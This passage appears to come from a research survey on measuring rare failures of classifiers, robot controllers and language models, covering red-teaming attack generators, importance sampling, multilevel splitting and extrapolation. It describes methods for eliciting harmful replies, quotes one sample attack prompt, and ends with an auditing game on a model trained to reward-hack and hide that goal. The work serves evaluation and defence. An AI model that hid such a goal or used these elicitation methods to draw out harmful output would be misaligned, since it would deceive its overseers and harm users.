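The ambiguous images described earlier covered 38 pairs of digits and 28 pairs of clothing classes. Booth and colleagues also sampled images at a series of target confidence levels between "T-shirt" and "trousers". Most of the intermediate images had short sleeves at the top and two separate legs at the bottom. The legs appeared even when the target was 90% T-shirt, which suggests that sleeves count heavily towards "T-shirt".

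All the ambiguous pairs came from the VAE. Sampling failed for most pairs with the GAN, even though its images are more realistic. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, the GAN scored 12 for digits and 29 for clothing, while the VAE scored 72 and 88. Most of the VAE's ambiguous images were blurry.

Booth and colleagues considered two explanations. The classifier may be overconfident, so that almost no sharp image gets an even split, or the method may be worse at finding ambiguous images than ones the classifier is confident about. They trained a new classifier to give ambivalent answers, and the GAN produced ambiguous examples with it for the ten pairs they show. This favours the first explanation, since the method could find ambiguous images once they existed.

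The 38 and 28 pairs therefore mainly show how the classifier treats blurry images, which may be useful to a developer who expects blurry scans. The GAN's failures and the test set's 12 ambiguous digits both indicate that such images are very rare in clean handwriting.

### Classes missing from the training data

A generator can also produce kinds of objects that the classifier wasn't trained on. When Booth and colleagues added cones to the CLEVR scenes, the classifier, which was trained only on cubes, cylinders and spheres, was 92.5% confident that a scene with no cubes contained five. For Fashion-MNIST, they trained a classifier on pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and a GAN on the other five classes. Understandably, most of the examples that the classifier confidently labeled as sandals or ankle boots were sneakers. It also labeled some bags as ankle boots.

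The bag errors and the test-set results come from different classifiers, so the bags aren't evidence of a failure that the test set missed. The classifier that confused bags with ankle boots had never trained on bags and couldn't have labelled them correctly. It hadn't trained on trousers either, and would have got all 1,000 trousers in the test set wrong. The classifier in the test-set comparison made only three confident mistakes on trousers, so it must have trained on them, and presumably on bags too. The shoes misclassified as bags are a fairer example of what sampling can find, because that classifier had trained on all ten classes.

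### The domain-adapted classifier

The comparison of two digit classifiers described earlier also needs a closer look. On confident samples, the one that researchers had adapted to handwriting scored 0.72, against 0.80 for the unadapted one, with 100 hand-labelled images each. If the images were independent draws, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

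so the gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large nearly one time in five.

Most of the gap comes from the digit 1. The adapted model was wrong on all ten images that it confidently classified as 1, while the unadapted model was right on six of its ten. On the other nine digits, the adapted model scored 80% and the unadapted model 82%. Averaging the digits equally also does not account for how often each model confidently predicts 1 in practice. The data are better evidence that the adapted model confidently misclassifies some 0s as 1s than that it is generally overconfident. The misclassification is also more useful for a developer to know about because it is a specific error to fix.

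### Robot controllers

RoCUS extends the method from classifiers to robots. The input is a task, for example a set of obstacles and a destination. The behaviour is a number calculated from the robot's path, such as the path's length or how far it strays from a straight line.

A noise width of 0.05 suits probabilities but not distances, which might be in centimetres or metres. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the inspector choose a share α of ordinary tasks, and set σ so that this share has behaviour within √3σ of the target. (A flat distribution with standard deviation σ extends √3σ to either side of its centre.) With α at 5%, the samples come roughly from the 5% of tasks whose behaviour is closest to the target. When the inspector wants the largest value instead of a particular one, the method converts the behaviour to a scale from 0 to 1, then sets the target to 1.

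In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross an area full of obstacles, and the researchers sampled tasks in which it kept close to a straight line. One of the three controllers they compared had learned by imitating paths from a planning program. In its samples, the robot mostly passed to the left of the obstacles. The controller's neural network has no built-in preference for a side, and repeated runs of the sampler gave the same result, so the bias probably came from the training data or from chance in training. The robot also passed very close to the obstacles. The researchers traced this to the training paths, which smoothing had brought close to the obstacles.

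These samples matched the request less closely than those for the other controllers. The imitation controller's average deviation fell only from 0.378 on ordinary tasks to 0.301 on the sampled ones, while the planning program's fell from 0.470 to 0.162. The left-hand bias in the samples is still real, but the samples are not the nearly straight paths the researchers asked for.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm mounted at the side of a table had to reach under a T-shaped divider to a target on its left or right. One controller failed so often that looking for failures would have revealed little, so Zhou and colleagues sampled its most successful attempts instead. In all of these, the target was on the left, because the arm's joints had less room on the right. After the researchers made the controller keep a greater distance from the divider, it succeeded on both sides.

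A simpler alternative is to run the controller on N random tasks and keep the k most extreme. Zhou and colleagues argue that the chosen tasks become more alike as N grows relative to k, and that the discarded tasks are wasted. But keeping a fixed share of the tasks would avoid the first problem, and the second matters only for rare behaviours. Each RoCUS analysis used 10,000 samples and discarded the first 5,000. If α is 10%, 10,000 random tasks would include about 1,000 suitable ones, all independent, whereas neighbouring samples in a random walk tend to be similar. If α is one in 10,000, the same number of random tasks would include only about one suitable task, and MCMC would be much more attractive.

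### Guidance functions

Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, let the inspector ask a wider range of questions. The inspector writes a guidance function G(x) that is low when the input x shows the desired behaviour, and the method samples from

p*(x) ∝ e^(−G(x)/τ),

where a lower temperature τ concentrates the samples on the best matches. G might be low when two models disagree, or when a small change to a model's parameters would alter its answer. The sampler follows the slope of G downhill, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects each step as in ordinary MCMC.

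Unlike the formula for Bayes-TrEx, this one has no factor for how common an input is. The inspector can add a term that keeps the samples close to a real example, or run the walk in an image generator's latent space. Without either restriction, the method is closer to adversarial search that returns varied results.

One experiment compared two models that predict whether applicants for home-equity credit will repay. The models had similar accuracy, 71.8% and 70.5%, and disagreed on 5.5% of test cases. They disagreed on 90.1% of the generated cases. This shows that the sampler can find disagreements, but not that the models disagree on more than 5.5% of real applicants, because the generated applicants differed noticeably from real ones. For example, many had gone much longer without opening a credit account. A lender would have to find out whether such people ever apply before deciding whether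 these disagreements matter.

A wine experiment produced less realistic examples. The researchers asked for wines that a decision tree would assign to one region with certainty while a random forest (a model that averages many trees) was uncertain between three. They acknowledge that the resulting 50 wines necessarily lie outside the real data. For instance, their average ash content was 1.83, while the averages for the three regions were all between 2.44 and 2.46. The decision tree had relied on colour intensity alone to classify them, which is useful to know about the tree even though the wines are unrealistic.

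The most convincing experiment used generated images only to suggest a hypothesis. Kıral and colleagues generated images that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, would label "goldfish". The results were mostly orange patches, often with a dark spot like an eye, which suggested that the classifier relies on colour. They then tested this on 50 real goldfish photographs. ResNet50 recognised 48 of the originals, but only 34 in greyscale and 31 with red and blue swapped. It still recognised 46 with green and blue swapped, which leaves the red channel unchanged. For zebras, it recognised 48 out of 50 both in colour and in greyscale.

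Colour clearly matters for goldfish, though ResNet50 still recognised two thirds of them without it. The evidence comes from real photographs, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether the generated images were plausible. The same procedure would have let participants in the slice-discovery study catch their false hypotheses.

### Sampling prompts

For a language model, the counterpart of Bayes-TrEx would sample prompts in proportion to how plausible they are and how reliably they produce the behaviour. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, attempted this with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a prompt x is

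R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ).

T(x) is the probability of toxicity that a classifier gives the target model's replies, as a geometric mean over several replies. π₀(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, and β and γ set how much each factor counts. The attacking model π learns by minimising

(log(Z · π(x) / R(x)))²,

where Z is a constant that it learns at the same time. If this error reaches zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the proportional sampling the researchers want.

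The optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty, given in the section on adversarial search, has much the same form. The two methods differ mainly in training. The GFlowNet also learns from stored prompts and from prompts sampled from a deliberately more random version of itself, so its training data keeps including kinds of prompt that ordinary reinforcement learning would soon stop producing.

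In practice, the two factors were hard to balance. For example, "Develop a plan for disrupting the work of a pharmacy" and a longer request about forging credit card rewards are both grammatical and score almost the maximum for toxicity, but the plausibility factor is about e⁵⁷ times larger for the pharmacy prompt. Every extra word makes a prompt less probable, so this target strongly favours short ones. If plausibility is given less weight, the attacker may write odd text that exploits the classifier's mistakes.

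Against models with safety training, the GFlowNet alone drew few toxic replies. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from training that passed a threshold for both toxicity and plausibility, and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them. Against the small model Gemma-2b-it, the share of prompts that drew toxic replies rose from 12% to 85%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98%, but its prompts were nearly identical, and they failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, between 23% and 77% of the time.

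When Lee and colleagues ran the novelty-reward method of Hong and colleagues, it found no toxic replies from Gemma-2b-it or LLaMA2-7b-chat. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, but the examples they printed were hardly toxic. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier for this model, so the results may differ only because the classifiers define toxicity differently. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own results also depend on the classifier.

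The second stage gives every prompt in the collection equal weight, so a prompt that is a million times as probable as another no longer appears more often for that reason. The final attacker produces varied attacks, but not in proportion to the reward, so an auditor can't treat its most frequent themes as the most common failures. The success rates don't reflect this drawback. It may not matter for safety training, since Gemma-2b-it became more robust after training on these prompts than after training on those from the other methods. *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (2025) later reused the two-stage procedure to train an attacker, then combined and mutated its prompts to find better ones.

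Even a perfect GFlowNet would rely on the ordinary language model's probabilities to determine which prompts are plausible. Real users make typos, paste in long documents and refer to earlier conversations, and those probabilities may represent such prompts poorly.

### Sampling replies

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo avoids this problem by sampling replies instead of prompts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, fix a prompt s₀ and draw replies s from

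σ(s | s₀) = p₀(s | s₀) · φ(s) / Z(s₀).

Here p₀ is the target model's probability of giving the reply, and φ is a score for the behaviour. The target model defines which replies are typical, so no separate generator has to approximate this.

φ applies only to complete replies, but the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program therefore writes many replies in parallel, and after each token a "twist function" estimates how high each unfinished reply is likely to score. If 3 out of 100 unfinished replies have begun to turn hostile, the program makes several copies of each, drops many of the others, and continues. It records a weight at each step to correct for the copying. The ideal twist function would give the average final score over all the ways the model might finish the reply. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the researchers train a network to approximate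 it. A poor twist function makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimate of Z.

If φ is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for all others, Z(s₀) equals the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues define. The same calculation can therefore produce both examples of a rare behaviour and an estimate of its probability, whereas MCMC doesn't provide the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues can also check how closely their samples follow the target distribution. Given an exact sample from the target, they calculate an upper and a lower bound on log Z, and the gap between the bounds limits how far the distribution of their samples can be from the target. This can reveal, for example, that a method has missed a whole kind of bad reply. An exact sample may be impractical to get for a very rare behaviour, though, because the obvious way is to keep querying the model until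 the behaviour occurs. Booth and colleagues had no comparable general test for Bayes-TrEx.

The inspector still has to choose the prompts, because sampling a chatbot's replies can reveal its worst answers to a given question but not which questions people will ask.

### The generator, the latent space and empty results

All the methods that sample inputs depend on assumptions about which inputs are typical. A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier will share the gaps in that data. If the photographs include no white dogs, the generator is unlikely to produce the white dogs that the classifier gets wrong. For robots, the tester writes down the distribution of tasks by hand, so anyone can read the assumptions and dispute them. Zhou and colleagues recommend using this distribution to represent conditions that differ from those in development.

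Latent spaces also have to be small for the walk to explore them well. Booth and colleagues used five numbers per image, and Kıral and colleagues used ten for digits. In the goldfish experiment, the final 256-by-256-pixel images had latent codes of 16,384 numbers. Kıral and colleagues had to start with tiny images and enlarge them in stages to make them coherent, and the results still looked more like orange patches than fish. Better image generators exist, but greater realism doesn't by itself make a space with thousands of dimensions easier to search.

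Finally, an inspector may take an empty result as good news, a danger Booth and colleagues warned of. Their trousers search shows how easily this could happen, since finding no confident mistakes might only mean that the walk never left its starting region. Running several walks from different starting points helps, because their results will differ if some are stuck. But if the failures occupy a small region that every walk misses, the results will be similar and the sampling will pass the usual checks.

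## Experiments that estimate how often rare failures occur

When random testing finds no failures, it gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, from the rule of three. To estimate the rate itself, researchers make failures common and then correct the estimate for that change (importance sampling), approach failures through a series of milder events (multilevel splitting), or extend a trend in the worst test results to a much larger number of uses (extrapolation).

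The results are hard to compare, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean very different things. Perhaps one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail every time, or perhaps every prompt makes it fail once in 10,000 tries. The overall rate is the sum over all prompts x of

D(x) · p(x),

where D(x) is the probability that a user sends x, and p(x) is the elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to x shows the behaviour. In the first case, sending the same prompt again teaches the developer nothing. In the second, a single prompt is enough if the developer samples it often enough.

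Most of the methods measure either how rare the failure-causing prompts are or how rarely a given prompt produces a bad reply, but not both. Researchers who study rare prompts usually make the model pick its most probable next token every time (greedy decoding), which removes the randomness from its replies. Those who study rare replies hold the prompt fixed, so the rate they get applies only to that prompt.

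### Importance sampling

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version does so half the time. About 500 of 1,000 replies from the altered version will be harmful. Harmful replies are 5,000 times as common in the altered version as in the original, so on average each one counts as 0.0002 of a failure. Together they count as about 0.1 failures in 1,000 replies, which matches the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

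In general, the researcher draws N replies from the altered model and calculates

(1/N) · Σ B(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where B is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply yᵢ under the original and the altered model. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so anyone with access to these numbers can compute both.

If every harmful reply in the example carried the same weight, 1,000 samples would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Random sampling would need about 10 million replies to be as precise.

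In practice the weights differ, sometimes enormously. Suppose the model produces two kinds of harmful reply equally often, but the altered version produces the second kind only once in a million replies. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the second kind and give half the true rate. About one batch in a thousand will include an example of it, which carries a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to 500 times the true rate. The average over all possible batches is exactly right, but an auditor has only one batch. With a typical batch, the auditor may not notice the problem, because the weights in it may all be equal.

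### Rare prompts in small models

Wu and Hilton started this work on language models with a problem whose true answers they could find. Their models had one, two or four layers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or Python code, and were 21 to 34 tokens long, with nearly every token random. A model "failed" when its most probable next token was a particular one, such as a certain word. Since the models always chose the most probable token, all the randomness was in the prompt.

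For each model and distribution, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and picked 256 tokens that appeared at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then estimated these rates from 65,536 runs of the model. The reference values are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens, which appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

Their importance sampling methods favour prompts that raise the model's score for the target token. The better of the two on larger models draws prompts in proportion to

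p(x) · e^(M(x)/T),

where p(x) is the prompt's ordinary probability, M(x) is the score and T is a temperature. This has the same form as the optimum for reinforcement learning with a penalty, given in the section on adversarial search. The difference lies in what happens next, because the researchers correct for how much more common they have made each prompt. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method could yield a rate in this way, as long as someone can calculate the correction.

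They compared importance sampling with a method that does not require finding a failing prompt. This method records the network's final internal activations on random prompts, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. The 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, enough for a few to produce even a one-in-a-billion token. Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both methods did better than random sampling.

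Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to importance sampling. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. No practical search can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The comparison also gave importance sampling an advantage it would lack in a real audit. Importance sampling often produced estimates of exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates. An auditor of a real model would not know those rates and could not correct the zeros this way.

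### Multilevel splitting

Suppose that the failure is a reply longer than 20,000 tokens. An auditor sends 100 random prompts and notes the length that the longest 10% of replies exceed. The ten prompts behind these replies become starting points for a random walk, which produces 90 more prompts and accepts only those whose replies also exceed that length. The auditor then finds the length that the top 10% of this new set exceed, and repeats the process. After four such levels, 30 of the 100 current prompts draw replies longer than 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is

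0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000, from about 500 evaluations. Random testing would need about a million prompts to produce 30 such replies. The 30 found by splitting are worth less than 30 independent failures, though, because walks from the same few starting points tend to produce similar prompts.

Unlike the walk in Bayes-TrEx, splitting yields a rate, because it tracks the share of samples that passes each level. But it needs a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure. If a judge gives every reply either 0 or 1, and the first 100 all get 0, there is no top 10% to start from.

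Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. The failure rates again ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and only the prompt was random. Their walk moves through the network's final activations instead of through prompts. The score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, and the failure occurs when the gap reaches zero. To keep the walk among plausible activations, they fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce. The accuracy of the estimated rate therefore depends on how well that distribution fits, and they traced some severe underestimates for strings of hexadecimal characters to a poor fit. The method also yields only activations, so an auditor has no failing prompt to read.

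They also dropped the adjustment based on known rates. Without it, importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Which of the remaining methods was best depended on the penalty for underestimating. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, for a true rate p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under this scoring rule, the method that recombines activations beat splitting because it systematically overestimated. Under a rule that treats the two errors about equally, splitting did better on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model.

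Parulekar and Liu conclude that an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, and a user who has to limit false alarms may prefer splitting. This is a sensible description of the trade-off, but choosing a method for its bias is a crude way to be cautious, because the overestimation grew as the tokens became rarer and an auditor can't measure it without knowing the true rate. Adding an explicit safety margin to a less biased estimate would be easier to defend, although the margin would have to be wide because splitting's errors varied more from token to token.

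### RareTrap

Outside auditors of a commercial model usually can't see its activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a version of splitting that requires only sending prompts and reading replies.

A random walk needs prompts that it can change in small steps. RareTrap starts from 200 random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small second model, called the surrogate. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a 40-token prompt, which need not form a sentence. The walk changes the prompt by changing the 200 numbers.

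The researchers looked for two behaviours that waste computing power. One was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The other was extreme repetition, which they scored as

1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄,

where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the reply that are distinct. A reply counted as a failure at 0.99 or above. They tested ten models with openly available weights for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only.

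Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, begins with 200 random prompts and stops if at least 20 of them produce the behaviour. It stopped there in 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behaviour. The reported estimates from as few as 200 evaluations come from these cases, which involved no splitting, so ordinary random testing would have been enough for them. For rarer behaviours, RareTrap took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

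In the splitting run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the random prompts drew replies of at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives an estimated rate of 3.35 in 10,000 for replies of that length, after 3,700 evaluations. Without splitting, the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated rate was 1.3%. In nearly all replies that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up the allowance and the user would have seen no text.

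Comparing those two numbers would be unwise. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Sonnet, which may partly explain Sonnet's low rate. The open models used greedy decoding, so only the prompts were random, whereas the two commercial models used their default sampling, so their rates reflect randomness in both the prompt and the reply.

A larger problem with applying these rates is that the prompt distribution is artificial. The surrogate determines which strings of tokens are common, so changing it changes the estimates. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The relative rates of two models also depend on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B produced overlong replies 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with one surrogate and 13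 times as often with another.

Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. A developer could use them to check whether a new version of a model runs on less often than the last one when given the same strings. To predict how many users will be affected, the developer needs realistic prompts, like those in OpenAI's deployment simulation. That simulation loses precision when failures are very rare.

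Within their own distribution, the estimates look sound in the cases that have been checked. In four configurations, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from random testing. The researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. RareTrap also saves the prompts and replies from each level, so an inspector can read them. In some, the model writes that it is confused or stuck but continues.

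### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on another try, because it picks its words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge classified as harmful.

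The second figure depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply among 10,000, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes. Importance sampling doesn't remove these mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies.

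To avoid drawing 10,000 replies, the researchers built an altered version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards harmful answers. They kept it fairly close to the original, because samples can't be usefully reweighted if the original would almost never produce them. Reweighted samples from the altered models matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in reply to innocent questions. It requires access to the model's weights.

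These rates are for one exact wording. When another model reworded each request in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful replies more likely, the chance of a harmful reply often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of replying harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such changes, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates drew harmful replies quickly. Measuring the rate for one prompt precisely therefore reveals little about the risk when another user words the same request differently.

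Yang and colleagues tried to reach much rarer replies with a method called iterative unalignment. They retrain a copy of the model to produce these replies more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. If the weights of the sampled replies become too uneven, the program strengthens the penalty. Training directly on failures would require examples of them, so the method uses a substitute signal, such as the probability the model gives a particular word at each step, whether or not it writes that word.

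They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, with prompts held fixed. Most of the events were appearances of a particular token in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. They could therefore check rates as low as one in a billion by adding up the probabilities the model gave the token along ordinary replies, even if the token never appeared.

For ten GPT-2 events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 replies to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while random sampling needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 replies. Including all computation, random sampling used about 950 times as much compute as the method.

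The method's advantage shrank for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, it was 11 times as efficient as random sampling for the rarest case, but less efficient than random sampling for the more common cases. Real failures are more complicated still. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. They suggest training the copy to issue such commands, a necessary step in the failure, and using the exact test to discard attempts made without the extra permissions. They have some preliminary evidence that a signal broader than the event can work, but the experiments don't show that it would work for such an agent.

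### Amplifying what training changed

In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire introduced model-diff amplification, which compares a model's next-token probabilities before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference. This makes rare behaviours easier to see, but the failure rate measured this way is not the real model's rate.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the same idea in reverse to get from one rate to the other. Its first example is Qwen3-8B, trained to compare secret tokens in a way that takes the same time whether or not they match. The model fails when it uses an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak the secret. In 2,000 attempts, typically neither the trained model nor the version before training fails, so a developer can't tell from that many attempts whether the training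 helped. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts.

ALE undoes the effect of the training and keeps going in the same direction until failures are common. One step is the difference between the trained and untrained models. In the example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at 4.5 steps beyond the untrained model. The logarithm of the failure rate falls in a roughly straight line as the number of steps decreases. The researchers can estimate the slope from the same batch, using the token probabilities to calculate how quickly each failing answer becomes less likely.

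The trained model is 5.5 steps away. With a slope of 1.5 per step (an illustrative number), its rate would be

(124/1,024) · e^(−1.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.00003.

A slope 10% too steep would make this estimate too low by a factor of 2.3, so the estimate depends heavily on the line being straight and the slope accurate. To choose a good distance, ALE first runs a scan that measures how far the amplified model has moved from the untrained one, which doesn't require anyone to judge the replies.

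The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts of the failures, and 37 were within a factor of three, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The prompts were fixed, so these too are rates for particular tasks. ALE mostly reduced the number of attempts that had to be judged. On short pieces of code, it needed about 14,000 judged attempts, against 56,000 for importance sampling with a judged pilot, but its scan brought the total number of attempts to 50,000. This saves a useful amount of work if people have to judge the attempts, but little if a program can.

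They also reweighted the replies in ALE's own batch, which directly tests the missing-failure problem in importance sampling. On two of the longer programming tasks, none of the failing programs seen in direct testing appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting gave one estimate 77 times too low and another 11 times too high, while extrapolating the line gave 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct count. Where the amplified model produced nearly all the same failing programs, reweighting was usually more accurate, and extrapolation once overestimated by a factor of five. The researchers could tell which case they were in only by comparing the results with the direct counts that ALE is meant to replace, although a large gap between the two estimates at least warns that one of them is far off.

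### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Importance sampling and splitting both work by producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, object that producing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation can instead estimate the failure rate from near misses alone.

Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, then estimate how the largest of these grows with the number of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the largest probability should be about 10⁻² among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no harmful replies could therefore expect some after release.

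Formally, they convert each probability p to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is a straight line in ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives this shape for a broad class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The method takes account of both kinds of randomness, since p describes the replies to one prompt and the line describes how p varies across prompts.

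In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than that of any harmful reply.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test with sampled replies, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

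Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because they needed real results to compare with. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Angell and colleagues removed one weakness by estimating the chance of any harmful reply instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They predicted the worst cases well, but the extrapolation was very short, from 30% of a collection of reworded requests to the other 70%. A random split will also usually put rewordings of the same request in both parts.

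### When the forecasts are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' chatbot messages that were marked "toxic" in the WildChat collection. The failure they studied was a reply that began with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for every one. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

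Their analysis makes this result more worrying, because with ten scores and the usual fitting method, chance alone should usually make the forecasts too high. Underestimates can arise when the scores of the riskiest prompts rise faster than a straight line, or when the test lacks a whole kind of dangerous prompt, which no fitting method can correct. In one of their own experiments, a particularly effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

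Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each substance with a single model following a single instruction, which may explain why their forecasts were less often too low. Real users are more varied, so an auditor should probably be suspicious of a forecast that predicts a low failure rate for them.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could also make a model more predictable by making it fail more often. In a version of the method without safeguards, the highest chance of failure on new prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's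 risk of failure.

They tested this on a small Qwen3 model with instructions to keep a password secret. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards. It also made leaks far less likely. The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later. They checked for this in a larger version by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

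The gain was much smaller on the toxic messages. The first attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, in orders of magnitude, fell by a bit less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of new messages.

The training requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, which developers usually lack. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be worthwhile mainly for developers who will later need many forecasts from small tests. The training also has to include the kinds of prompt that will matter after release, so a new kind of attack could still make the forecast wrong. An outside auditor has to assess the model as it is and so can't use this remedy.

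## Controlled tests on models with planted flaws

When an inspector finds three failures in an ordinary model, nobody knows how many the inspector missed. Researchers can count the misses only if they know the flaws in advance, so they deliberately train a behaviour into a model and ask someone who doesn't know what it is to find it.

A method's detection rate, the share of planted flaws it finds, determines how reassuring it should be when an audit finds nothing. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm, and the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. If the audit catches 60% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. This calculation assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, and the main doubt about these experiments is whether they are.

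### Auditing games

Researchers call this kind of test an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking as a goal and to conceal it. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found the goal. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

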